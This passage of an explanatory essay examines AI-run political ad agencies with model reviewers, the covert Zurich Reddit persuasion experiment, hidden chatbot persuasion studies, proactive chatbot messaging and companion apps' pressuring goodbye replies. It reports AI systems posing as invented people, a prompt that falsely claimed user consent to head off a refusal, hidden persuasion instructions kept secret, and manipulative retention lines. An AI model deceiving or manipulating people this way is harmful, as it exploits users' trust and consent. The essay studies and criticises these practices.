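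The industry also argues that buyers can judge products for themselves. They expect advertisers to exaggerate, they can read the product page, and they can often return what they bought. This argument is convincing when the mistake is obvious, as with the two pairs of handlebars on REI's bicycle, but much less so when the error is plausible, because buyers rely partly on the picture to judge the product.

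Personalisation weakens the argument further. Meta's background generator creates several pictures and shows the one the audience is most likely to respond to, so two people may see different advertisements for the same product. Buyers often rely on other people to notice a false claim and complain, which works less well when the people most likely to spot the mistake never see the advertisement that contains it.

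## A political advertising agency run by AI models

When Meta's software alters an advertisement, the advertiser can at least try to inspect the result. In an experiment that the newsletter Free Systems published in October 2026, AI models checked the advertisements themselves, as well as choosing the subjects, making the advertisements and dividing up the budget. They gained more than 100 subscribers, but probably at ten times the intended price or more, and Meta barred eight of their advertisements. The experiment is too small to show how well AI could run a political campaign, but it is useful for examining whether one model's review can replace a person's approval.

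In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, and that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. But Bohrnsen (2026) notes in *Building a fully automated political ads agency* that consultants and agencies still largely decide the budgets, wording and creative direction. Free Systems, which publishes research on AI and politics, wanted to see what would happen if models made those decisions.

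### Five roles in each agency

Free Systems set up four agencies, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. Each agency's job was to win subscribers for the newsletter, using $100 a week for Instagram advertisements and an archive of about 40 Free Systems posts. According to the brief, a new subscriber was worth about $1.

In each agency, a "boss" read the whole archive and told designers what to draft. An "art director" checked the draft against the articles before any picture was made, a job that a fact-checker or the client would do at a human agency. An "artist" then produced the advertisement, and a "critic" judged the result and ordered revisions, as a human creative director would. The boss split the budget and gave the go-ahead, which would normally require the client's agreement. After the advertisements ran, an "analyst" studied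 the results and the persuasion loop began again.

A person would once have read the advertisement during the source check, the critique and the final sign-off. Here the client was Free Systems itself, and Bohrnsen describes returning to check the agencies' work after four weeks. The team had already dropped Kimi after two weeks for its poor numbers, so it seems to have followed the spending more closely than the content.

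In the first week, all four agencies split their money roughly evenly among three advertisements to learn what their audiences liked. Three of them promoted the Dictatorship Eval, a Free Systems study of whether AI models help would-be autocrats, and the OpenAI agency's poster for it did best that week. That agency had reasoned that "the strongest cold-reader stopping mechanisms are visible reversals or contrasts", which roughly means that strangers stop scrolling when something surprises them. Google's Gemini attributed its own weak results to copy that lacked "either a tangible empirical finding or an urgent reason to subscribe". A finding gives readers a reason to subscribe, but it is hard to think of an urgent reason to subscribe to a weekly newsletter. An agency trying to offer one would probably have to invent it, as the AI Village agents did with their "TODAY ONLY" deadline.

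### What the money bought

The agencies made 79 pieces of creative work at about 14 cents each, or $11 in total. People viewed the advertisements over 27,000 times. By the fourth week the agencies were bringing in nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first, at less than half the cost per subscriber.

The agencies had $1,400 to spend over four weeks, with four running for the first two weeks and three for the last two. If they spent it all and won only slightly more than 100 subscribers, each subscriber cost nearly $14 on average, compared with the $1 target. Subscribers cost less in the later weeks. If the totals for the second and third weeks fell between those of the first and fourth, the first week brought in roughly 10 to 17 subscribers and the fourth brought in 30 to 50, at $6 to $10 each. The three remaining agencies would have needed 300 subscribers in a single week to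 reach the $1 target.

That price is not unusual for an unattended agent. *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run My Meta Ads* (2026) summarises a month-long test in which Giorgio Liapakis gave Anthropic's programming agent $1,500 to find newsletter subscribers, with about two minutes of human input a day. The agent found 243, at $6.14 each, when the target was $2.50.

The improvement over the month looks too large to be luck, but better advertisements are only one possible cause. Meta's delivery system also learns who responds. Dropping the weakest agency would lower the average cost even if the other three had learned nothing, and interest in AI and politics may have grown as the November midterms approached. Running the first week's advertisements again in the fourth week would have helped separate these explanations.

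The comparison between companies is weaker still. With 10 to 17 subscribers in the first week, the four agencies would have averaged about three each. An agency that truly averages three a week will get one or none about one week in five, so Kimi may have been worse than the others or just unlucky. There is also a possible conflict of interest. Reletter's *Free Systems*, a directory entry for the newsletter, lists its main writer, Andy Hall, as working at The Anthropic Institute, and Bohrnsen, who wrote up the experiment, singles out the Anthropic agency's early improvement.

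Free Systems had no human-run agency to compare with. A freelancer with the same archive and $100 a week might have done better or worse, but would certainly have charged more than 14 cents per advertisement. Winning a subscriber also doesn't show that an advertisement changed anyone's political views. *AI and Political Ad Content*, by the campaign technology investor Higher Ground Labs, describes a design that could measure this. In August 2024, Higher Ground Labs had agencies make 15 short advertisements about abortion with four different levels of AI use. It then used surveys to test their effect on presidential vote choice against a placebo.

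A newsletter is also easier to advertise honestly than a candidate. The art director could check a draft against the client's archive of articles, but nobody has a comparable archive for checking claims about an opponent's record. Unlike a disappointed subscriber, who can leave the next day, a disappointed voter has to wait for the next election. A real campaign would also face developers' restrictions on political use, although these may not stop it. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates had disclosed paying for an OpenAI subscription, despite such limits.

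The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that models can run the whole cycle of a small advertising campaign for a month, and that making the advertisements costs almost nothing compared with showing them. A campaign can now get a thousand versions of an advertisement for about $140, and paying people to read them would cost far more.

### The eight barred advertisements

Meta barred eight of the agency's 79 advertisements, about one in ten, for violating its policies. The share of submitted advertisements that were barred is higher if some of the 79 were never submitted. The agency produced all eight even though it had its own art director and critic.

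A missing disclaimer is one plausible reason Meta barred the eight advertisements. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisements on those subjects to carry one, and Meta rejects those that don't, either before they run or after its software or a user flags them. A poster about AI and dictators could easily count as political. But most of the agencies' advertisements would probably have had the same problem, and Meta barred only eight, so either its review was inconsistent or something else was wrong with those eight.

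The reason matters for judging the reviewers. If the advertisements lacked a disclaimer, they may still have been accurate, and an art director comparing them with the articles would have found nothing wrong. But if they were misleading, the internal checks missed the kind of problem they were mainly meant to catch.

A ban does little to teach the models not to mislead readers. Because the feedback loop counts subscribers, it treats a banned advertisement the same as one that attracted none. The easiest response is to avoid whatever wording triggered Meta's filter, even if the new wording leaves readers with the same false impression.

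### Whether a model's review can replace approval

A model can check every item in seconds, but most operators in the earlier cases did no such checking. Few human agencies would pay someone to reread a research article before approving a 14-cent advertisement. People who have to approve long queues of messages may also stop reading them carefully.

Some material is too long for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the research group METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents that had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words long or nearly so. METR spent roughly $400,000 on using models to help with the analysis, and still worried that the models might not be reporting accurately.

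Some evidence suggests that models can do this kind of work. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three models judged how other models had responded to requests for misinformation. In most languages, they typically agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time, but they did worse in Igbo. However, they only had to decide whether a model had complied or refused, which is much easier than deciding whether a poster overstates a study.

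In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested automatic detection of persuasive writing in six languages. Openly persuasive AI text could be easier to detect than human writing, but subtle AI persuasion consistently lowered the detectors' performance. An AI reviewer may therefore catch an obvious scare tactic but miss a headline that omits the main qualification of the study it cites.

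Reviewers can also object too often. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which models caught about 98% of "reward hacking", where an agent cheats to get a good score, but raised some 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That many false alarms is a serious burden for a person who must investigate each one, but an automated agency can just make another advertisement.

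But when drafts are easy to replace, an agency can keep submitting them until the reviewer approves one, which partly selects for the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer catches 85% of misleading drafts, and the artist replaces each rejected draft with one that is just as misleading. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one of five such drafts will get through.

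Those mistakes are unlikely to be independent if the same model writes and reviews. A model that judges its wording fair when writing will often judge it fair when reviewing. When models in Wei and colleagues' mock trials were asked about evidence they had invented, they often answered that it was true. Using another company's model as the reviewer would help, although models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same problems. A simpler bias is that the order of two texts can affect a model judge's verdict, so *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) had its judge compare every pair twice, in opposite orders.

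A reviewer's access to the source material matters as much as which model it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examined model judges using answers in which human annotators had marked errors. It found that feedback from a judge without access to the source material can be worse than no feedback, and that the damage accumulates. Free Systems was right to have its art director check drafts against the articles, but that check came before the artist made the picture and the critic ordered revisions. If the critic asked for a stronger headline and the new version did not go back to the art director, the final advertisement could contain a claim that no reviewer had compared with the research.

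The reviewers, like the writers, had the goal of winning subscribers. This gave them a reason to prefer the more exciting version of an advertisement, and their job did not reward them for protecting readers. Human creative directors also want their advertisements to succeed, so replacing the critic with an employee would not remove this bias. But an employee may refuse to approve a false advertisement for fear of being embarrassed, sued or dismissed. Telling a separate model reviewer to look only for misleading claims, and hiding the subscriber figures from it, would partly substitute for this accountability.

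The agency had no independent reviewer, so Meta was the first outsider to check its advertisements. Meta checks them against its own policies, not Free Systems' articles, and earns money from those it accepts. Its review also misses many advertisements it should catch. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* that many of these advertisements, for apps that make fake nude pictures of people without their consent, came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. Meta also restricts content it should allow. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that the company blamed system errors for restrictions on the No Kings coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula, and that it is automating more of its moderation anyway. An advertisement could therefore pass from an AI writer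 through an AI critic and Meta's software to a voter before any person had read it.

Model review is a useful filter, especially if the reviewer is a different model, sees the sources, and checks the final version. It doesn't replace human approval, because the operator still doesn't know what is in the advertisements. Free Systems could have had one person read all 79 pieces at five minutes each, which would have taken less than seven hours over four weeks. At $30 an hour, that is about $200, which is 18 times what the advertisements cost to make but only a seventh of the agencies' budget for showing them.

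## Covert persuasion experiments on Reddit users and survey participants

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum to see whether they would change people's minds. The Zurich researchers say they read every comment before posting it, whereas Free Systems had left the checking to models. They still posted comments that falsely claimed to come from a rape survivor, and readers did not know they were in an experiment. Human approval of each message therefore does not ensure that recipients have consented. Later studies, whose participants did consent to take part, measured how much such messages persuade people. Hidden arguments had little effect in ordinary chatbot use, which raises the question of whether covert influence wrongs people even when it barely persuades them.

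### How the comments reached the forum

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView has almost 4 million members. Members post opinions, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each to one of three methods. With the generic method, the models saw only the post. With the personalised method, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third method used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, much as El and Zou trained theirs on winning sales pitches. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate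 replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. The winner appeared under one of the team's accounts after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

In the prompt for guessing personal traits, the researchers falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They then told it not to worry about ethics or privacy, so the false statement was presumably meant to prevent a refusal.

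The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers posted 1,783 AI-generated comments over roughly four months. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account claimed to be "a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape" at 15, and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators' statement to the forum, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, also lists accounts posing as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

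### What the human review covered

The researchers told the moderators that they had "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful". The only evidence is their own word, but there is little reason to doubt it, since having reviewed the comments makes them harder to excuse.

A reviewer would have had to look up what Heifer had written to catch the false endorsements in AI Village. The Zurich reviewers knew that a model had written the comments, so they could tell at once that "as a Black man" was false. They evidently did not count a false identity as harm. In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the researchers argue that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". That defends the opinions in the comments, but much of the complaint was about the false identities attached to them.

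A reviewer who had also checked for truth would have stopped the comment written as an invented survivor. But checking could not have made up for the lack of consent, because even a truthful and polite comment would have been part of an experiment that its target had not agreed to join.

The researchers' best point is that members of this forum ask strangers to argue with them. The members' situation is therefore very different from that of Rob Pike, who had not invited any email. But the forum banned undisclosed AI, so members who asked for arguments had not agreed to argue with a hidden AI, nor had they asked anyone to build a profile from their old posts.

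### The claimed success rate

According to the draft, 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those from the specially trained model and about 3% of human comments. The personalised comments also did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team discarded posts that were later deleted. If annoyed posters were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The 3% average also includes hasty human replies, although the comparison with experienced members partly addresses this problem. A delta is easy to give and may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The results also do not separate comments with invented life stories from the rest, so some of the AI's success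 may have come from lying.

Profiling the people who wrote the posts was one of the most invasive parts of the experiment, and it brought almost no benefit. If each method got a third of the 478 posts, the gap in success between the personalised and generic comments was about two posts.

### Who answered for the study

The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and fully comply with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the rules. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it first.

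The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members on 26 April. They quote the university as responding that the study "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, so suppressing it would be disproportionate. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers then decided not to publish. They later issued a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

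The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning and with the draft, which cites the university's approval. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she first had to determine whether to investigate the university or individuals. The researchers have remained anonymous, so although a person checked every comment, the people who received the comments cannot find out who that was.

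### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides much better evidence on how persuasive AI systems are. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who had agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

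The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen online workers did, and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Forty-three of the debaters then trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They began to use more facts but did not become measurably more persuasive.

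The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54-word replies. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that the AI won by supplying more material rather than by understanding people better, although the researchers limited speed and length together, so their separate effects are unknown. More worryingly, participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

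In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with fundraisers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the charity Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p.

The participants were paid volunteers, however, and the fundraisers had to type instead of talking. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

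### Eight weeks of hidden argument

That study guaranteed a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

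For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

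Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour. By that measure, eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, since its margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the hidden argument did produce a tiny shift, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

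The hidden arguments were rare. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of users in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Rarity only partly explains the weak effect, because even among users who received the argument, the estimated shift was about a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark is easy to ignore, and many users had read theirs weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation took place only minutes before it. The other study found that such effects fade, so timing probably explains part of the gap between 1 and 21.

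Users also partly noticed the change, rating the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

The effect could be smaller or larger outside the study. Many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, so their views on a contested election issue would probably be harder to shift. The participants were also unusual, since fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited signed up, and they were paid to keep chatting. On the other hand, the instruction was deliberately mild, and a determined company could train its model to be more persuasive. Still, the result fits the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that AI's success in studies has not shown up in the real world.

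In an earlier part of the same project, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions about five times as much as the eight weeks of remarks on basic income did, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently work when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

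### Moral judgements after five minutes

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report lasting changes from even shorter conversations. In Hong Kong, 53 participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

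The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the harsh ratings averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 just after it, and 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 who had also given mild ratings, those rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Changes in how much punishment people wanted were inconsistent.

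People who give an unusually extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so some of the change could have happened without it. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled this out. A harder problem is that the control conversations had nothing to do with the acts, so the study cannot separate the effect of the secret instruction from that of thinking about a case for five minutes. An even-handed chatbot discussing the same case, like the one in the social media test, would have been a better comparison.

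The abstract also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation. The claim that participants remained unaware of the influence is based on the fact that they found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because people can like someone who is plainly trying to change their mind. The study makes a lasting shift plausible, but it does not show that the shift depended on concealment.

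### Whether weak covert influence wrongs people

Suppose a chatbot company does to its customers, without asking them, what Velez and colleagues did to volunteers. Dana, the bakery owner, asks the chatbot whether she can afford a tenth employee. It answers well, then adds two sentences in favour of basic income, which the company secretly wants to promote. Dana's opinion of basic income does not change.

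On one view, the company's concealment is enough to wrong Dana. She thinks the chatbot is working for her, so she is less wary of it than she would be of a lobbyist. The company has taken away her chance to decide how much to trust it. Similarly, a landlord who secretly searches a tenant's flat wrongs the tenant even if he finds nothing. On this view, the company also wrongs customers who never hear about basic income, just as patients who never need a drug still have a complaint against a doctor who takes secret commissions on it.

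On the opposing view, a hidden aim is wrong only if it causes harm or makes people reason badly. If the two sentences are true and relevant, Dana can weigh them and reject them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly contrasts rational persuasion with manipulation by deceit. This view has the advantage of permitting ordinary tact. For example, a teacher who chooses a novel in the hope that it will make her pupils kinder does them no wrong by not telling them why she chose it.

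The teacher's example shows that concealment isn't always wrong, but it doesn't excuse the company. Pupils expect teachers to have such hopes, and she could admit to hers if a pupil asked. Dana has good reason to assume that nobody is paying for political remarks in her business advice. In simulated conversations, the default model from the basic-income experiment kept its instructions confidential when asked about them, so a customer like Dana might not learn the truth even by asking. Covert influence wrongs people when it exploits an assumption they are entitled to make, whether or not it changes their minds.

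The size of the effect still matters to how serious the wrong is. A shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million users would mean 100,000 changed votes, even though few individual users would have been affected. The sender also cannot assume that the messages will fail to persuade. The Zurich researchers ran their experiment because they did not know how persuasive the comments would be.

Inventing a survivor was wrong on either view. Readers give weight to a survivor's account because it comes from somebody who was there, and this one did not. An anonymous comment that only gave a sound argument about teachers' pay is a harder case. It would be innocent on the harm view, while on the view defended here it would still break a promise the forum had made to its members, though a much smaller one.

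Some of the damage also occurs even if nobody changes their mind. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, real survivors who tell their stories there will also face more suspicion.

### Whether disclosure would have ruined the study

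The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Their argument has some merit. People who know they are in a persuasion experiment may be on their guard, and Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, think some research in their field is impossible without deception. But Swissinfo reports that they also think participants must know from the start that they are taking part in research, and must agree to the use of their data.

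Velez and colleagues met that standard while studying hidden influence. They warned people during the consent process that they might encounter persuasive information, but kept the chatbot's instruction secret. The warning made the study somewhat less realistic, as they acknowledge, but they were still able to run it.

Labelling the comments as AI-written might not have ruined the results either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive policy messages were, although most participants believed the labels. Users who take pride in their forum's human debate might have been more hostile. Labels would certainly have improved the experiment by ruling out the invented identities, since an account labelled as AI cannot credibly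 claim to have been raped at 15.

The researchers could also have asked the moderators, who say they would have refused. As a commenter on Retraction Watch put it, expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking. The same commenter, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. That would have preserved some of the surprise, because members would not have known which posts were part of a study.

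If the members had said no, the researchers could have studied the question in other ways. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This is less realistic, because the people who wrote the posts can't reply, but it deceives nobody. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend public-interest experiments in general. An important question justifies spending more time and money on designs that people will accept, but it does not entitle researchers to overrule them. The outcry also led the Zurich researchers to abandon publication, and with it much of the public benefit they had cited in their defence.

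## Chatbots that message users first

Companies have begun letting chatbots start conversations as well as answer questions. Unlike the members of the Reddit forum, who did not know that an AI system was writing to them, chatbot users know what it is, have an account, and may have told it about their health or their marriage. Some of the messages are clearly useful, while others are meant to keep people using the chatbot. Recipients often can't tell which kind they have received, because the wording can be the same.

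### Meta's follow-up messages

In July 2025 Business Insider described leaked training documents for Omni, a Meta project to teach chatbots to message users first on Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Alignerr, a company that prepares training data, was helping Meta train them. Anyone can create these chatbots in Meta's AI Studio, and they have their own personalities and remember past conversations. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* quotes part of a sample message in which a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offers suggestions for the user's next film night. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature.

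A Meta chatbot character could message a user first only within 14 days after the user had started a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user did not reply, the character could send only one follow-up, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the guidelines on the business purpose, which was to give users something worthwhile and so bring them back and improve "user retention". According to TechCentral.ie (2025), Meta did not design the feature as a remedy for loneliness.

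These limits are stricter than those the AI Village agents had when they wrote to strangers. But sending a chatbot five messages doesn't mean a person wants to hear from it again, since they can send five in two minutes while trying to get one clear answer.

### Muse and dots

Later in 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which sent users one briefing each morning on subjects they had chosen. It has since replaced Pulse with scheduled tasks. The company concludes in its help page *ChatGPT Pulse* that proactive features are most useful when they are personalised, lead to action and are "steerable by the user".

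The personal agents that followed have more freedom. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 for adults in the United States, who can use it through its own app or WhatsApp. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and makes unprompted suggestions. One of Meta's promotional examples reads "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?"

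OpenAI calls its equivalents dots. Since late October a dot has been able to text its user "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The texting began as a test for Pro subscribers in the United States. In December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, though possibly without the texting. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

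Muse runs behind a system called Sentinel, which allows low-risk tasks and asks for approval before anything consequential. Dot users choose what the agent may do alone, can pause it at any time, and have to turn on texting themselves. A dot can text only its own user. Users can't approve each message an agent sends them, because the request for approval would itself be a message. They have to set the limits beforehand, without knowing what the agent will message them about.

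Messaging users first can go wrong even when the message is helpful. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer a message from her sister on the encrypted service Signal. Surprising messages like this have unnerved Meta's own staff. The reminder might have been welcome from a friend who had been in the room, but from an agent it also revealed how much the agent could see.

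### Whether a message can serve somebody else

Meta says Muse contains no advertising and that it keeps users' conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this is a company policy rather than a technical guarantee. A promised version of Muse, in which Meta could not observe what happens inside the user's workspace, would come closer to a guarantee.

OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company is testing "Sponsored Agents", which businesses pay for, but a person has to click an advertisement before the conversation begins. That click is an important protection. If a shop could pay for a place in a dot's price alerts, the alert would look the same as one that nobody had paid for, and the user would have less reason to be suspicious than with an ordinary advertisement.

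Even with a ban on advertising, Meta would still have a commercial interest in messaging users. Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, so any message that brings a subscriber back may help Meta keep the subscription. There is nothing wrong with that if the message is useful, but it becomes a problem when the company sends the message in order to keep the customer. The best evidence of this practice comes from companion apps.

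### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots reply when a user tries to leave. The company faces a similar choice when deciding whether a chatbot should message first, because in both cases the user has stopped talking and the company wants them to continue.

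The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to software. Across three collections of real conversations, the share with a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and people who had written more were more likely to say goodbye.

They then collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps. The users were simulated, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". OpenAI's GPT-4o chatted with each companion for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six kinds of pressure and counted only those they agreed on.

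In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one kind. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31.0%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used none. "The number was much, much larger than any of us had anticipated," De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025).

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each participant received either a neutral farewell or one of five lines modelled on the apps, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines these results. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used several tactics.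 They exclude the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye (3.2%), because the experiments did not test it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the 374 pressuring replies | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
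| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" (grabbing the user's arm) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Every line kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The abstract's "14×" refers to the increase in messages after the "one more thing" line. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. The line added about three messages and 82 seconds to the conversation.

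Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" line worked. A second experiment found the same effect after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five lines, but not the extra time, which suggests that participants protested in short bursts. The evidence about anger is weaker because participants rated their feelings only after the chat, and arguing with Jessie could have made them angry. Among 250 participants who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm.

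The most effective line also annoyed people least. It did not significantly increase their wish to stop using the app, while the clinging and arm-grabbing lines raised it by more than 20 points. A company that tracked both time spent and cancellations would therefore tend to remove the lines users hate and keep the most effective one. Yet that line is arguably the most deceptive of the five, because there is no "one more thing" when the language model sends it. The model generates one only if the user asks what it was.

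The audit has limits as evidence about the companies. The goodbye came after four exchanges, so "You're leaving already?" was a fairly natural reply. On several of the apps, users create the characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will act jealous. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the pressure came from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody planned. The example of Flourish suggests that a companion app can operate without such pressure, but one example is not enough to tell whether its business model is the reason.

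### The same words for three reasons

Suppose that Dana, the bakery owner, has a hospital scan on Thursday. On Friday evening an app on her phone sends her this:

> Hi Dana, how did Thursday go?

The message could be a reminder. On Monday Dana asked the app to check in on Friday, so that she would write down what the doctor said before she forgot it.

The message could also be a caring check-in. Dana never asked for it, but she mentioned she was dreading the scan, and the developer programmed the app to ask once about events that users say worry them.

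In another case, Dana's subscription renews on Saturday. The company's software predicts that she will cancel, searches her conversations for a subject she is unlikely to ignore, and picks the scan.

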